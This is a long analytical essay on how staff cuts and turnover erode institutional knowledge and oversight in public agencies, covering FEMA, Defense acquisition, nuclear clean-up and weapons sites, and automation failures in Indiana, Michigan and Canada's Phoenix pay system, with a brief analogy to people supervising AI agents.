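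Oversight also includes rare tasks, such as taking over when a system fails, which staff may go years without practising. *Organizational Memory and Snap Back Performance in Public Agencies* (2025) examines a rare task, the COVID-19 vaccination campaign of 2021. It uses 45 states' payroll records to test whether recent turnover or the retention of employees with long experience better predicted how well health departments performed.

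Recent turnover mattered more. This is a little surprising, since one reason to keep veterans is that they remember the last emergency. Perhaps few of them had run a vaccination campaign on that scale. Or perhaps staff most needed to know who currently did what, which a wave of departures disrupts even if the longest-serving staff remain. If the second explanation is right, an organisation can't protect itself just by keeping a few experts while everyone around them changes.

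The study estimates that cutting turnover by one percentage point would cost state health departments about $1.6 billion in extra pay and bring $2.4 billion in benefits from lower mortality. Those figures depend on turnover being a cause of higher mortality. The pandemic may itself have driven out staff in the states it hit hardest, and the success of a vaccination campaign also depends on whether residents want the vaccine.

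### Can forgetting help?

Stark notes that forgetting can free an agency from bad habits, so a moderate rate of turnover may help it. People who have always done a job one way may defend that method after the reason for it has gone, while newcomers have less to unlearn. An and Meier (2022), in *Optimal Turnover Rates and Performance in Public Organizations*, set out theoretical expectations about what the best rate might be.

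Staff morale is better evidence for this argument than NIFA's record grant times, which may be partly due to the many extra grants specialists it hired. In a ranking based on a survey of federal employees, NIFA's score for engagement and satisfaction fell from 45 in 2018 to 20 in 2019, then rose to 70 in 2021. ERS's score went from 67 to 37 to 79 over the same years. The people who worked at the agencies after the move were apparently happier than those who worked there before it. But morale may also have risen because relocation was no longer a threat and many employees could work from home.

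But turnover at both agencies was well above moderate in fiscal 2019. GAO estimates that departures that year equaled 44% of the staff ERS had at the start of the year and 55% of NIFA's. In fiscal 2018, about one in ten employees had left each agency. If there is a useful rate of turnover, it is presumably well below the 2019 rates.

Rapid cuts are also a poor way to get rid of bad habits. USDA officials said that employees decided whether to move based on family, a spouse's career and obligations at home. These factors are unrelated to whether a person's knowledge is out of date. An agency that wants to drop a bad procedure needs someone who understands why it exists and can tell that the reason no longer applies. After a mass departure, the new staff may keep a useless rule because they are afraid to change it, or drop a useful one because the failure it prevents hasn't happened recently.

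### The federal cuts of 2025

In 2025 the US government cut its staff on a far larger scale. Counts of the cuts range from about 50,000 people to more than 320,000, mainly because they measure different things at different times.

The Wikipedia article *2025 United States federal mass layoffs* gives several counts of the staff cuts. In May 2025 the *New York Times* had counted more than 58,500 confirmed cuts, 76,000 buyouts and 149,000 further planned reductions, together about 12% of 2.4 million civilian workers. CNN's July count of at least 51,224 included only people whom agencies had laid off or planned to lay off. In August the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, said that just under 200,000 workers had already left. Many others had accepted deferred resignation, agreeing to leave but staying on the payroll for some months, so far more workers had agreed to leave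 than had left.

By the end of the year the totals were closer together. An administration official told Statecraft, a newsletter that interviews policymakers, that the workforce would shrink from about 2.4 million to about 2.1 million. SpaceNews' *Leaders can be replaced, institutional knowledge cannot* (2026) reports more than 322,000 departures and describes the resulting 13% drop as the largest single-year decline since the end of the Second World War. Departures can exceed the net fall in staff because agencies also hire people during the year.

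Dismissals were a small part of this reduction. According to the official, firing probationary employees (mostly recent hires, who have weaker job protection) and formal layoffs accounted for roughly 25,000 of it. The rest came from deferred resignation, early retirement, other payments to leave and ordinary attrition. For organisational memory, who left matters more than whether they resigned or were dismissed. Early retirement removes people with long service, and firing probationary employees removes some of those who might have learned from them.

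The American Society for Public Administration (ASPA) reported on a panel discussion where the loss was estimated at "roughly two million years of institutional experience" in a single day, when the deferred resignations took effect. The figure gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure the knowledge lost. It counts a person's thirtieth year in a job the same as the first, though people in most jobs probably learn much more in the first. It also doesn't account for what colleagues and records retained.

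### FEMA after the cuts

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads the federal response to disasters, so it has to do its most important work at short notice and under pressure. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (August 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts of what the cuts did to an agency. It makes three kinds of claims that deserve different amounts of confidence: solid numbers on departures, officials' accounts of the harm those departures caused, and warnings about future disasters.

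In fiscal 2025, 4,321 people left FEMA, about 17% of its average workforce and 55% more than the year before. That rate was far below NIFA's during its move and moderately above FEMA's own recent rate of about 12%. But the loss was much heavier among senior executives. FEMA usually had between 95 and 100 of them, and 58 left between 20 January 2025 and 10 January 2026, compared with an average of just under 13 a year in the three previous fiscal years. Only 24 of the 58 left through programmes that encouraged departures.

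FEMA also could not replace people as ERS and NIFA had, because a hiring freeze began in January 2025 and FEMA lifted it only partially in May 2026. From October 2025 to mid-May 2026, the agency hired 134 people while 2,545 left, or 19 departures for every hire. New employees can't learn from experienced staff who left before they arrived.

FEMA officials at headquarters and in seven of the ten regions told GAO that the agency had lost leadership and institutional knowledge through its programmes to reduce staff. In some regions, many people with less experience in the role were temporarily filling leadership posts. Officials also said that firing probationary employees had sometimes removed engineers, grant specialists and others who were hard to replace. One region reported no significant effect from losing leaders. These officials are well placed to know, but they were describing their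 own agency's losses, and GAO did not test what the remaining staff could do.

There is less evidence that lost experience has harmed the public. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, survivors who phoned FEMA faced long waits, and some calls went unanswered. FEMA officials explained that the agency had cut its extra call-centre support by about half once demand returned to normal early in the year. The harm came from having too few people to answer phones, rather than from staff not knowing what to do.

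The figures for available staff also do not clearly show the effect of the cuts. FEMA began the 2025 hurricane season with 15% of its main disaster workforce free to deploy, compared with 17% a year earlier. In November 2024, after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 4% were free. Most of the others were already working on earlier disasters. The shortage of trained staff also predates the cuts. GAO found a staffing gap of about 35% at the start of fiscal 2022.

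The departures more plausibly harmed FEMA's handling of grants. Officials in six regions said that losing staff who oversaw grants had made their work harder. At the same time, the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, was requiring its secretary to approve every contract, grant and award above $100,000, which some officials said caused delays. GAO concluded only that the staff losses and the approval requirement together may have limited FEMA's ability to administer grants on time.

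An older FEMA case shows more clearly how turnover can do harm. After Hurricanes Irma and Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, GAO interviewed officials in three municipalities about the recovery. The officials said they had to repeat the same conversations with FEMA because its staff kept changing. In one municipality, the assigned FEMA contact had changed at least six times. FEMA may have kept the post filled throughout, but each replacement had to learn from local officials what the previous one had known.

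GAO's predictions about the next large disaster are reasonable. Officials in one region expected inexperienced staff to make large responses harder and less efficient. FEMA can call on volunteers from other agencies, but those agencies had also made cuts, and officials expected about 240 volunteers for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025. Such predictions have also become harder to check. FEMA suspended its targets for how many staff each type of disaster work needs and changed how it collected staffing data, so GAO could not compare the staffing gaps of 2025 and 2026 with earlier ones.

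FEMA withdrew its strategic plan in May 2025 and had not replaced it by July 2026. According to court filings that GAO cites, FEMA's offices assessed their needs and recommended keeping about 23,000 staff, but the plan FEMA sent to its parent department in December 2025 proposed 11,383. GAO found no sign that FEMA had based the lower number on an analysis of its workload. GAO published its findings on 4 August 2026, before the usual peak of the Atlantic hurricane season, so its warnings about large or simultaneous disasters were still forecasts.

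## What happens when the people who leave are the overseers?

The agencies that moved out of Washington mostly did their own work, so when their people left, reports and payments fell behind. Governments also employ officials to oversee contractors who build weapons or clean up waste. These officials must know enough to judge whether the contractors are doing the work properly.

These officials are probably the closest parallel in government to staff who supervise AI agents. They can't redo all the work, so much of what they know about it comes from the contractor's own reports. They can reject or stop work, but only after noticing that something is wrong. A contractor can also keep digging up waste when nobody is checking.

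Contractors are easier to supervise than AI agents in at least one way. They employ people who understand the work, and some of those people may speak up about a problem or later take a government job. An office that has let its own experts go and uses an AI agent to do the work may have nobody like that to ask.

### The Defense Department in the 1990s

The US Defense Department's acquisition workforce buys weapons and services and checks on the companies that supply them. According to GAO's *Acquisition Workforce* (2002), the department cut the civilian part of this workforce by almost 50% between 1989 and 1999, to about 124,000 people. Base closures, changes in purchasing methods and instructions from Congress contributed to the cuts.

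The two bodies most directly responsible for watching contractors were the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which examines what contractors charge, and the Defense Contract Management Command, which checked whether they delivered what they had promised. GAO's *Acquisition Management* (1998) reported that they had lost about 19% and 27% of their staff, respectively, since 1993. Officials at both said they had responded by reorganising their work and concentrating on the riskiest contracts.

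GAO counted these losses in 1998 but did not measure their effect on oversight. A clearer warning came in 2000, when the department set up a task force after concluding that its acquisition workforce was close to a crisis, because as many as half of the remaining staff could be eligible to retire by 2005. In 2002 GAO reported that the department saw serious imbalances in its staff's skills and experience, and feared losing highly specialised knowledge. Both warnings were mostly about people who had not yet left.

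Rebuilding was slow to start. The task force made 31 new recommendations in October 2000, and by April 2002 GAO judged that the department had completed four, was working on 24 and had dropped three. The department also lacked accurate, current data about its workforce, so it would have had trouble identifying the skills it had lost. In April 2009 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, announced a plan to add about 20,000 acquisition staff by 2015, partly by replacing contractors with government employees. That was about a sixth of the number cut in the 1990s, and the target date was 16 years after the cuts ended.

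It's harder to show that the cuts weakened oversight. The whole department was shrinking after the Cold War, and a smaller department may need fewer buyers and auditors. Between 1993 and 1997, the number of civilian acquisition staff fell by 24%, only somewhat more than the 17.5% fall in the department's total staff.

The work then became harder. By 2002 the department was spending about $100 billion a year on developing and buying weapons, and tens of billions more on services and information technology. GAO expected this spending to grow substantially and new technology to require new skills. More spending and more complicated weapons would have produced more cost overruns and disputes even if the department had kept all its staff. Neither GAO report measured the share of contractors' errors that officials caught before and after the cuts, which would be needed to separate this effect from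 the effect of losing staff. The defence case is therefore good evidence of how long an institution can take to start replacing its overseers, but weak evidence of what it missed in the meantime.

The department recently cut staff again, reducing its total civilian workforce by about 10%, more than the 5% to 8% it had aimed for. GAO found that it had not adequately analysed the effects, according to MeriTalk.

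### The nuclear clean-up office

The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management cleans up sites contaminated by decades of nuclear weapons production and research. According to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), the office spends about 95% of its $8 billion annual budget on contractors, who employ more than 25,000 people. The main job of the office's own staff is to oversee these contractors.

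That staff fell from 1,272 to 856 in the two years to the end of fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). With 25,000 contractor employees, the ratio rose from about 20 contractor employees per federal employee to about 29. The table combines these figures with those in GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024).

| Federal staff | End of fiscal 2023 | End of fiscal 2025 | Change | Vacancy rate, 2023 | Vacancy rate, 2025 |
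|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General engineers | 251 | 174 | −31% | 27% | 51% |
| Nuclear engineers | 36 | 19 | −47% | 12% | 55% |
| General physical scientists | 163 | 117 | −28% | 7% | 30% |
| All staff | 1,272 | 856 | −33% | 17% | 45% |

The vacancy rates depend on the office's fiscal 2023 estimate that it needed 1,515 people. Officials told GAO in March 2026 that they were reassessing that need and that a lower estimate would eliminate some of the vacancies. The office had no plans to reduce its work to match a lower estimate. If it decided it needed only 950 people, its overall vacancy rate would drop to about 10% without any hiring.

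Of the 409 people who left in fiscal 2025, 312 took deferred resignation, and 180 (44%) held jobs that the office considers mission-critical, such as engineering. This does not suggest that overseers left at a higher rate than other staff, because the office had classed 74% of its staff as mission-critical in 2023, although GAO may not have counted the same jobs both times. An office can lose many specialists without targeting them if it offers almost everyone the chance to leave.

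The largest group of these officials works at Hanford, in Washington state, which made nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for US nuclear weapons. The site still stores 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary) reports that federal staff there fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025, which is a drop of 31%, not the 37% in its title. The 96 people lost included 29 engineers and scientists in mission-critical jobs.

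New staff will take a long time to replace the overseers who leave. *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds* (Barber, 2026) quotes GAO's finding that directors of some Hanford projects can need up to ten years to become fully qualified. Officials there said someone with two to five years at the site can still be considered a new hire. By that standard, many staff with more than two years' service at ERS and NIFA would count as new hires.

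Even before the cuts, the office depended heavily on a few individuals. In 2024 GAO described "single point of failure" positions, whose duties nobody else on the staff could perform. Hanford had identified 13. Some people in such positions across the office could not take holidays or attend training. At the Los Alamos field office, only one federal employee had qualified through the site's technical qualification programme, and that person also ran the programme.

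The office had been filling gaps with support contractors, who help officials oversee the companies doing the clean-up. They could do most of what federal staff did except sign official documents. Headquarters estimated that the office had 275 support contractors in fiscal 2023, but the sites and offices reported about 790. Headquarters counted four at the Carlsbad field office in New Mexico, which itself reported 112. GAO could not determine why the figures differed. Some support contractors work part-time or for short periods, which may explain part of the difference, but it also suggests that headquarters had a poor idea of who was doing the oversight.

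One small office in New York had no federal staff who could do the required safety reviews. Two retired federal employees did them as contractors, travelling from Idaho and Virginia for three weeks at a time. Officials said the contractors could have trained successors, but the office had no new federal staff to train.

### Did fewer inspections lead to accidents?

The clearest link between understaffing and accidents comes from the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear waste repository that the Carlsbad office oversees. Energy Department investigations in 2014 and 2016 found that inadequate nuclear safety management and staffing at the office helped cause accidents at the plant, including a fire and a radiation leak. Several positions lacked qualified people, including one for a nuclear safety specialist who was supposed to cover several areas of expertise.

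GAO drew on these investigations in 2024 when it found that staff shortages at the clean-up office had contributed to missed safety inspections, delays, cost overruns and accidents. Investigations of particular accidents are better evidence than managers' predictions of trouble. But the investigators found that staffing was one cause among others, and GAO's account does not show that Carlsbad used to inspect more often, so the office may never have had enough qualified people.

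The problem persisted at Carlsbad. The office had four posts for facility representatives, the officials who watch a contractor's daily operations on site. In September 2023, three were vacant and the person in the fourth was eligible to retire. The news site NOTUS later reported that all four posts were empty, along with a related director's job. That left the repository with the best-documented history of weak oversight without a federal employee in its main oversight jobs, although support contractors may be covering some of the work.

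An Energy Department review in April 2023 found that staff shortages at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had kept officials from assessing safety systems as often as the department's guidance specified. One set of facilities that stores and transfers waste had a single federal engineer, whose job combined two kinds of safety work. GAO did not connect any accident to the missed assessments. The site may have needed fewer checks than the guidance specified, or it may have been lucky.

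A third case comes closer to showing fewer checks followed by a visible failure. The clean-up office's headquarters is supposed to assess whether its field offices oversee contractors effectively. According to GAO, headquarters did not draw up annual schedules for these assessments from 2020 to 2023, and from 2024 it drew up schedules but did not carry out the scheduled assessments. It did some narrower assessments, such as those required before a nuclear facility starts operating, and sent staff to help field offices that lacked people and expertise.

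In 2023 the contractor at Los Alamos found that workers at three nuclear facilities were not properly qualified for their tasks, which included handling nuclear materials. Work stopped, and waste disposal and clean-up fell 90 days behind. At the Idaho site, 15 incidents between June 2024 and February 2025 put workers at risk of excessive radiation exposure. Most happened during routine work, and the lapses included not wearing dosimeters, which measure radiation dose, and ignoring marked boundaries. Headquarters officials did not know about the Idaho incidents until GAO asked, although the contractor and the field office said they had reported them.

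Both failures came after headquarters stopped its regular assessments, but this doesn't show the assessments would have prevented them. Headquarters was meant to check the field offices and would not necessarily have looked at workers' qualifications. GAO also gives no count of similar failures before 2020. The assessments stopped five years before the mass departures of 2025, so those departures can't be why they stopped. The Idaho case is better evidence of a failure to notice, since the information existed but the people at headquarters who could have compared it with other sites never used it.

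Staff at the office's headquarters and business centre were not completing audits, quality control, mentoring and knowledge management, among other activities, according to a 2020 study by the US Office of Personnel Management. This suggests that the first tasks overworked overseers drop include those that find errors and prepare successors.

### Relying on the contractor's own checks

Officials told GAO that they expected to rely more on contractors' assurance systems, particularly because of staff shortages. Contractors use these systems to monitor their own performance, record problems and stop them from happening again. Relying on the systems is reasonable if they work, because a contractor knows its operations in more detail than any visiting inspector, and officials can spend their limited time on the most dangerous activities.

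But the officials still need to judge how far they can trust the system. The Hanford and Idaho field offices declared that their contractors' systems were generally effective for 2021 and 2022. Neither office had defined "effective" or set criteria for it, and GAO could not work out how the offices had reached their conclusions.

One contractor at Hanford reviewed a sample of 33 problems from its two most serious categories and found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them, nearly 40%. A broader Energy Department assessment in 2024 found that contractors had inadequately managed 25% of the issues in a representative sample from nine sites. Four contractors had classified hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements or suggestions, so they acted on them late or not at all.

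These figures describe what contractors did with problems that someone had already recorded. They leave out problems nobody noticed, so they don't measure a human reviewer's hit rate. They do show that a long list of closed issues is weak evidence that a contractor has dealt with them. To check, someone with enough knowledge has to reopen a sample.

Incentives probably caused some of the errors. An internal review at Los Alamos found that staff were reluctant to enter problems in the system and that managers pressed them to rate problems as minor. Energy Department officials said contractors had an interest in presenting favourable figures. At the three sites it studied, GAO found no evidence that the office had ever withheld part of a contractor's fee because the contractor's assurance system performed badly.

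The comparison is inexact because an AI agent has no fee to protect, but the overseer faces a similar practical difficulty. If people check an agent mainly by reading its summary of its work, or by asking another automated system to review it, they need an independent way to find out how often the summary or review is wrong. An organisation that has lost its experts will be tempted to depend on the agent's account for the same reason that the clean-up office expects to depend on its contractors.

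Progress on the work is an even poorer substitute. Headquarters officials told GAO that signs of a working assurance system include delivery on time and on budget, with no stoppages. Cary reports that officials also said the 2025 vacancies had not yet caused a work stoppage. That is good news if the work is safe, but work at Los Alamos stopped because the contractor found that its workers were unqualified. A site that did not check qualifications would have kept working and looked better by this measure.

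### Security at nuclear weapons sites

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), another part of the Energy Department, maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile and oversees about 70,000 contractor staff. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, found that NNSA's federal workforce had fallen by 236 people, or 11.9%, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal 2025.

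This cut is much smaller than the clean-up office's, but NNSA officials told GAO that it had led them to scale back some federal oversight, including of the security of nuclear materials (Bureaucracy Times, *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires*, 2026). At one unnamed field office, the security staff responsible for that oversight had shrunk by about 40%. Newhouse (2026) also reported GAO's finding in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*.

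An agency that cuts 12% of its staff overall may have one team that loses 40%, and that team may lose everyone who knows a particular building or type of alarm. NNSA's environment, safety and health office also shrank by 24%, from 79 people to 60. The government's hiring freeze exempted national security jobs, yet over four quarters NNSA hired only 35 people while 256 left.

The officials' statement is direct evidence that they reduced oversight, because they were describing what they had stopped doing. It does not show whether the remaining checks are good enough, and neither GAO's summary nor the two articles link the reduction to a security failure. Such a link could take years to appear, if it ever does, because serious thefts of nuclear material are rare and a security weakness may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

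Not every later problem at NNSA would result from the cuts. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects rose from $2.1 billion in GAO's 2023 assessment to $4.8 billion by June 2025. NNSA was adding staff for most of that period. GAO attributed the overruns and delays to management, suppliers and the cost of inputs, so comparing only staff numbers and overruns would be misleading.

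NNSA officials told GAO that they hoped to use technology and artificial intelligence to become more efficient, but that restrictions in classified settings and their staff's limited expertise constrained this use.

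## What happened when governments cut staff and automated at the same time?

NNSA officials hoped technology would make up for some of the people they had lost. Four governments had already tried something similar. Indiana automated much of its welfare administration, Michigan its search for unemployment fraud, Canada its government payroll and Australia its recovery of welfare debts. Each cut or sidelined experienced staff at about the same time, and each project went badly enough to prompt a long series of audits, court rulings or inquiries.

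Lost knowledge alone does not explain all four failures. A system with wrong rules, unfinished software or an unlawful purpose will produce errors even if all the experienced staff stay. Lost knowledge can explain why nobody noticed the errors, but not why managers ignored people who reported them.

### Indiana's welfare offices

Caseworkers in Indiana's county offices used to meet applicants in person, collect their documents and decide whether they qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and other benefits. In 2007 about 1,500 of them moved from the state's payroll to a private contractor's, according to Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018). They then took tasks from a shared queue instead of each following an assigned group of families. So the state lost much of its knowledge of past cases even where the caseworker stayed.

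Justice David (2016) gives the state supreme court's account of the project in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*. In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and a group of partner companies. People would apply online or through a call centre, and central staff would decide their cases. When the system reached its first twelve counties in October 2007, IBM and the state immediately saw that applications took too long, the call centre struggled and staff did not follow proper procedures. The state extended the system anyway, eventually to 59 of its 92 counties.

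In public, officials praised the new system. In May 2008 the head of the welfare agency told legislators that Indiana was serving more people, and sooner, than ever before. That October a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. In November IBM proposed fixes for continuing problems to the agency's head, but in December Governor Mitch Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it".

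Indiana made its first formal complaint in March 2009, about 17 months after the pilot began. A new agency head sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, wrongly categorised documents and high staff turnover. The federal agency responsible for Medicaid then reported complaints from applicants, lawyers and advocates about unanswered applications and people wrongly removed from the programme. In October 2009 the state gave notice that it was ending the contract.

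Eubanks counts more than a million denied applications between 2006 and 2008, 54% more than in the three years before. That count is a poor estimate of how many people the new system harmed, because it includes correct denials and some of the increase predated the system or came from the recession. The financial cost is clearer, at $437 million over 36 months according to an appeals court ruling quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*.

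The lawsuits lasted another decade. In 2012 a trial judge found mostly for IBM but blamed both sides, and Law360 (2012) reported the remark that "Neither party deserves to win this case". Higher courts disagreed about the contract. The state later won $128 million, against which the trial court credited IBM with about $49.5 million (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019). The Indiana Supreme Court upheld $125 million of the state's award as direct damages (Indiana Courts, 2019).

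The courts in these cases did not decide whether lost knowledge caused the failure, because they were ruling on whether IBM had broken its contract. Justice David held that the recession and the floods of 2008 did not excuse IBM, since it had not used the contract's procedures for raising them. That doesn't mean they had no effect. Unemployment more than doubled and the state expanded IBM's work eleven times, which would have strained any system.

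Indiana's remedy is better evidence that local knowledge mattered. In September 2009 the state decided to keep much of the technology but return eligibility decisions to local offices, with more face-to-face contact. This was probably easier because offices in 33 counties had never switched and were still doing the job the old way.

Noticing was not the main difficulty in Indiana. IBM and the state knew about the problems during the pilot, and the state kept going.

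### Michigan's fraud detector

When a claimant's account of their earnings didn't match their employer's, unemployment examiners in Michigan could ask both sides what had happened and judge whether the claimant had lied or made an honest mistake, or the employer was wrong. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency cut about 400 jobs, roughly a third of its staff, around the time the state launched its new automated system in October 2013.

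The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, took over much of this judgement. It compared claims with employers' quarterly wage reports, and could spread the wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If a worker earned $5,200 in the first four weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine, this averaging would show wages of $400 in each of the 13 weeks, and the worker would seem to have hidden income throughout the claim.

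MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. The claimant then had to repay the disputed benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could seize tax refunds and wages to collect it.

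The people the system accused saw its errors first, followed by their lawyers and local reporters. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a year of reports about innocent people facing fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In December 2016, 38 months after the launch, it disclosed that 93% of the first 22,427 automated fraud findings it had reviewed were wrong.

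Michigan's unemployment fraud findings were often wrong even when an employee had been involved. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it was reviewing about 28,000 more cases and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. When it finished in August 2017, it had found errors in 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings and in 44% of about 22,600 findings that involved an employee to some degree.

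The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the employees contributed. But their review was a weak check, since it left 44% of accusations wrong. The employees may have lacked experience, been short of time or applied the same bad rule as the machine, and we can't determine which from the error rates alone.

MiDAS falsely accused about 40,000 people. The system cost about $47 million to build. The agency refunded roughly $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. These amounts don't include the harm to falsely accused people who went bankrupt or had their credit ruined.

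The rule that treated silence as proof of fraud was mostly to blame. It would have produced false accusations however many staff the agency had, although experienced examiners might have objected after calling a few of the people involved. The cuts made those calls less likely. Because the agency lost people as well as knowledge, it would have struggled to investigate thousands of extra cases even if all the remaining staff had been experts.

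Of the four cases, Michigan comes closest to an institution that did not notice it was failing. Its figures looked like success because every false accusation raised both the number of frauds detected and the penalties due. Managers who already believed that fraud was common could easily read those figures as proof that the system worked, although investigating a sample of the cases would have shown that it did not.

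The agency later made errors in the opposite direction. A state audit covering 20 months found that it had set fraud penalties too low at least 49% of the time and had not programmed its fraud software correctly, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. In December 2023 the agency promised to replace its "antiquated" technology (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

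### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada removed its experienced pay advisers before it switched on the new software, so we can see some of the effect of losing them separately from the effect of the software. About 2,000 advisers in 101 departments and agencies processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. The work was hard because federal pay followed more than 80,000 rules, many set by collective agreements with unions.

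*Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study by the consulting firm Goss Gilroy, found that the 40-year-old pay system depended on the knowledge of specialists who were already leaving at a high rate before the reform. The government had good reason to fear that the system would break down, and the reform was partly an attempt to address that risk.

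Between May 2012 and early 2016, the Canadian government eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser posts in 46 departments and replaced them with 460 at a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The prime minister said the centre would bring jobs to the town, which was losing a firearms registry office. Many advisers did not move there. In testimony on openparliament.ca, an official described 700 eliminated positions and a "loss of critical capacity and expertise". The 700 is probably the net loss after subtracting the new posts. The other 55 departments kept their own advisers, about 800 in all.

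#### A fall in output before the launch

Before pay work moved to a centre in Miramichi, each adviser handled an average of 184 employees' pay files. The government expected this to rise to 200 at the centre and then to at least 400 once the new software, Phoenix, was running, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). In July 2015, six months after the centre finished hiring, each adviser could handle only about 150. The auditors attributed the lower capacity largely to a lack of training and experience.

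That is a drop of about 18% per adviser, and Phoenix can't have caused it because the centre was still using the old system. It is one of the few measurements of what an office loses when beginners replace veterans at the same task. But it covers speed rather than accuracy, and distance may explain part of the drop, since advisers in Miramichi could no longer ask a manager in person what a form meant.

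The drop also came on top of a much larger cut in the number of advisers. By then the centre had taken on 92,000 files but could handle only about 69,000. Unprocessed pay requests rose from about 42,000 in January 2015 to 96,000 a year later, partly because departments were still transferring their work. The government did not change its productivity forecast and transferred another 92,000 files.

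#### Unfinished software and unheeded warnings

Phoenix was supposed to automate many of the calculations that advisers had done by hand. IBM told the government in 2012 that it would cost C$274 million to build, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The three executives in charge made up the difference by removing or postponing more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. The auditors checked 111 of the functions that advisers were supposed to have at launch and found 30 missing. A fifth of the others had failed testing, and nobody had retested them.

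In June 2015, the executives cancelled the only planned pilot because of major defects and a shortage of time. Pay advisers never completed the final round of tests, so the government missed the easiest way to use their knowledge. They were the people most likely to know which unusual combinations of shift work, leave and acting pay would break the system.

Phoenix launched in February 2016 despite many warnings. Advisers in Miramichi had complained about their workload, and fourteen departments and agencies had raised serious concerns shortly before the launch. Gartner, a consulting company, had warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time, and recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system alongside it. The executives did not consider Gartner's report before the launch. The deputy minister in charge heard about the project's progress only from the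 executives, who said everything was ready.

The auditors called the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight" and concluded that the executives did not understand the importance of the warnings. If that is right, the executives failed to listen partly because they lacked knowledge of pay work. An executive who has never processed pay may see "retroactive pay postponed" as one item on a list, while a pay adviser would expect thousands of wrong pay cheques.

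The errors began at once. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reports that 30% of sampled employees had a pay error in April 2016, and 51% a year later. The department running Phoenix took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem and about another year to understand it better. At first it blamed much of the trouble on staff who entered information wrongly or late.

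By June 2017, more than 150,000 employees served by the pay centre had outstanding requests, and unresolved errors across the government totalled over C$520 million. The department had analysed only six of the roughly 200 custom programs that might have been causing the errors.

#### How much of this was lost knowledge?

Pay errors rose across all departments and agencies, including the 55 departments that kept their advisers. This rough comparison indicates that the loss of experienced staff wasn't the whole problem. Phoenix clearly caused errors that even experienced people couldn't prevent. The published error rates combine departments that kept their advisers with those that didn't, so it's unclear from them whether the first group did somewhat better.

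The loss of experience more clearly affected the backlog and the government's options. In January 2016, officials told senior colleagues that postponing Phoenix also carried risks, including a shortage of pay advisers to keep the old system running. The officials wanted to go ahead, so they may have exaggerated. But the government had spent almost four years cutting the staff it would have needed during a delay.

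The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* says in its summary of the lessons that the project "reduced capacity too early". In May 2026, Arianne Reza, the deputy minister now responsible, similarly blamed the failure on underestimating how hard it would be to move the staff and replace the system at the same time.

#### Phoenix after ten years

Reza's remarks appear in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a set of briefing papers for a parliamentary committee. On 25 March 2026 the pay centre had 206,000 transactions waiting, including 92,000 that were more than a year old. The backlog was 65% smaller than at its peak in January 2018. The department put pay accuracy at 98.4%.

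People still do much of the work the software was meant to take over. In the month to 25 March, the centre processed 104,000 transactions, 79,000 of them manually. The department is now considering using artificial intelligence to automate more of the work.

Auditors have repeatedly found a larger backlog than the department reported. In 2017 their count of outstanding requests was 29% higher, because the department left out those it considered duplicates or financially unimportant. The auditors objected that an adviser has to open a request to find out whether it matters. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* reports 155,217 transactions more than a year old at the end of September 2025. The department's dashboard had shown 136,000 six days earlier.

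The government had spent C$310 million on the reform and expected it to save C$70 million a year. By June 2025 the cost of fixing the problems had reached C$5.1 billion, according to an official quoted in Duggan (2025), *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official*. PIPSC's *Ten years after Phoenix* gives a union estimate of nearly C$5 billion since 2017.

The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* lists C$937.5 million in spending for that year, including about C$166 million for regular pay operations, which any pay system would have required. The remaining C$771 million is eleven times the annual saving the government had promised. Later figures may be harder to get because, according to the Public Service Alliance of Canada's *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, the Treasury Board has recommended that the government stop reporting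 these costs publicly.

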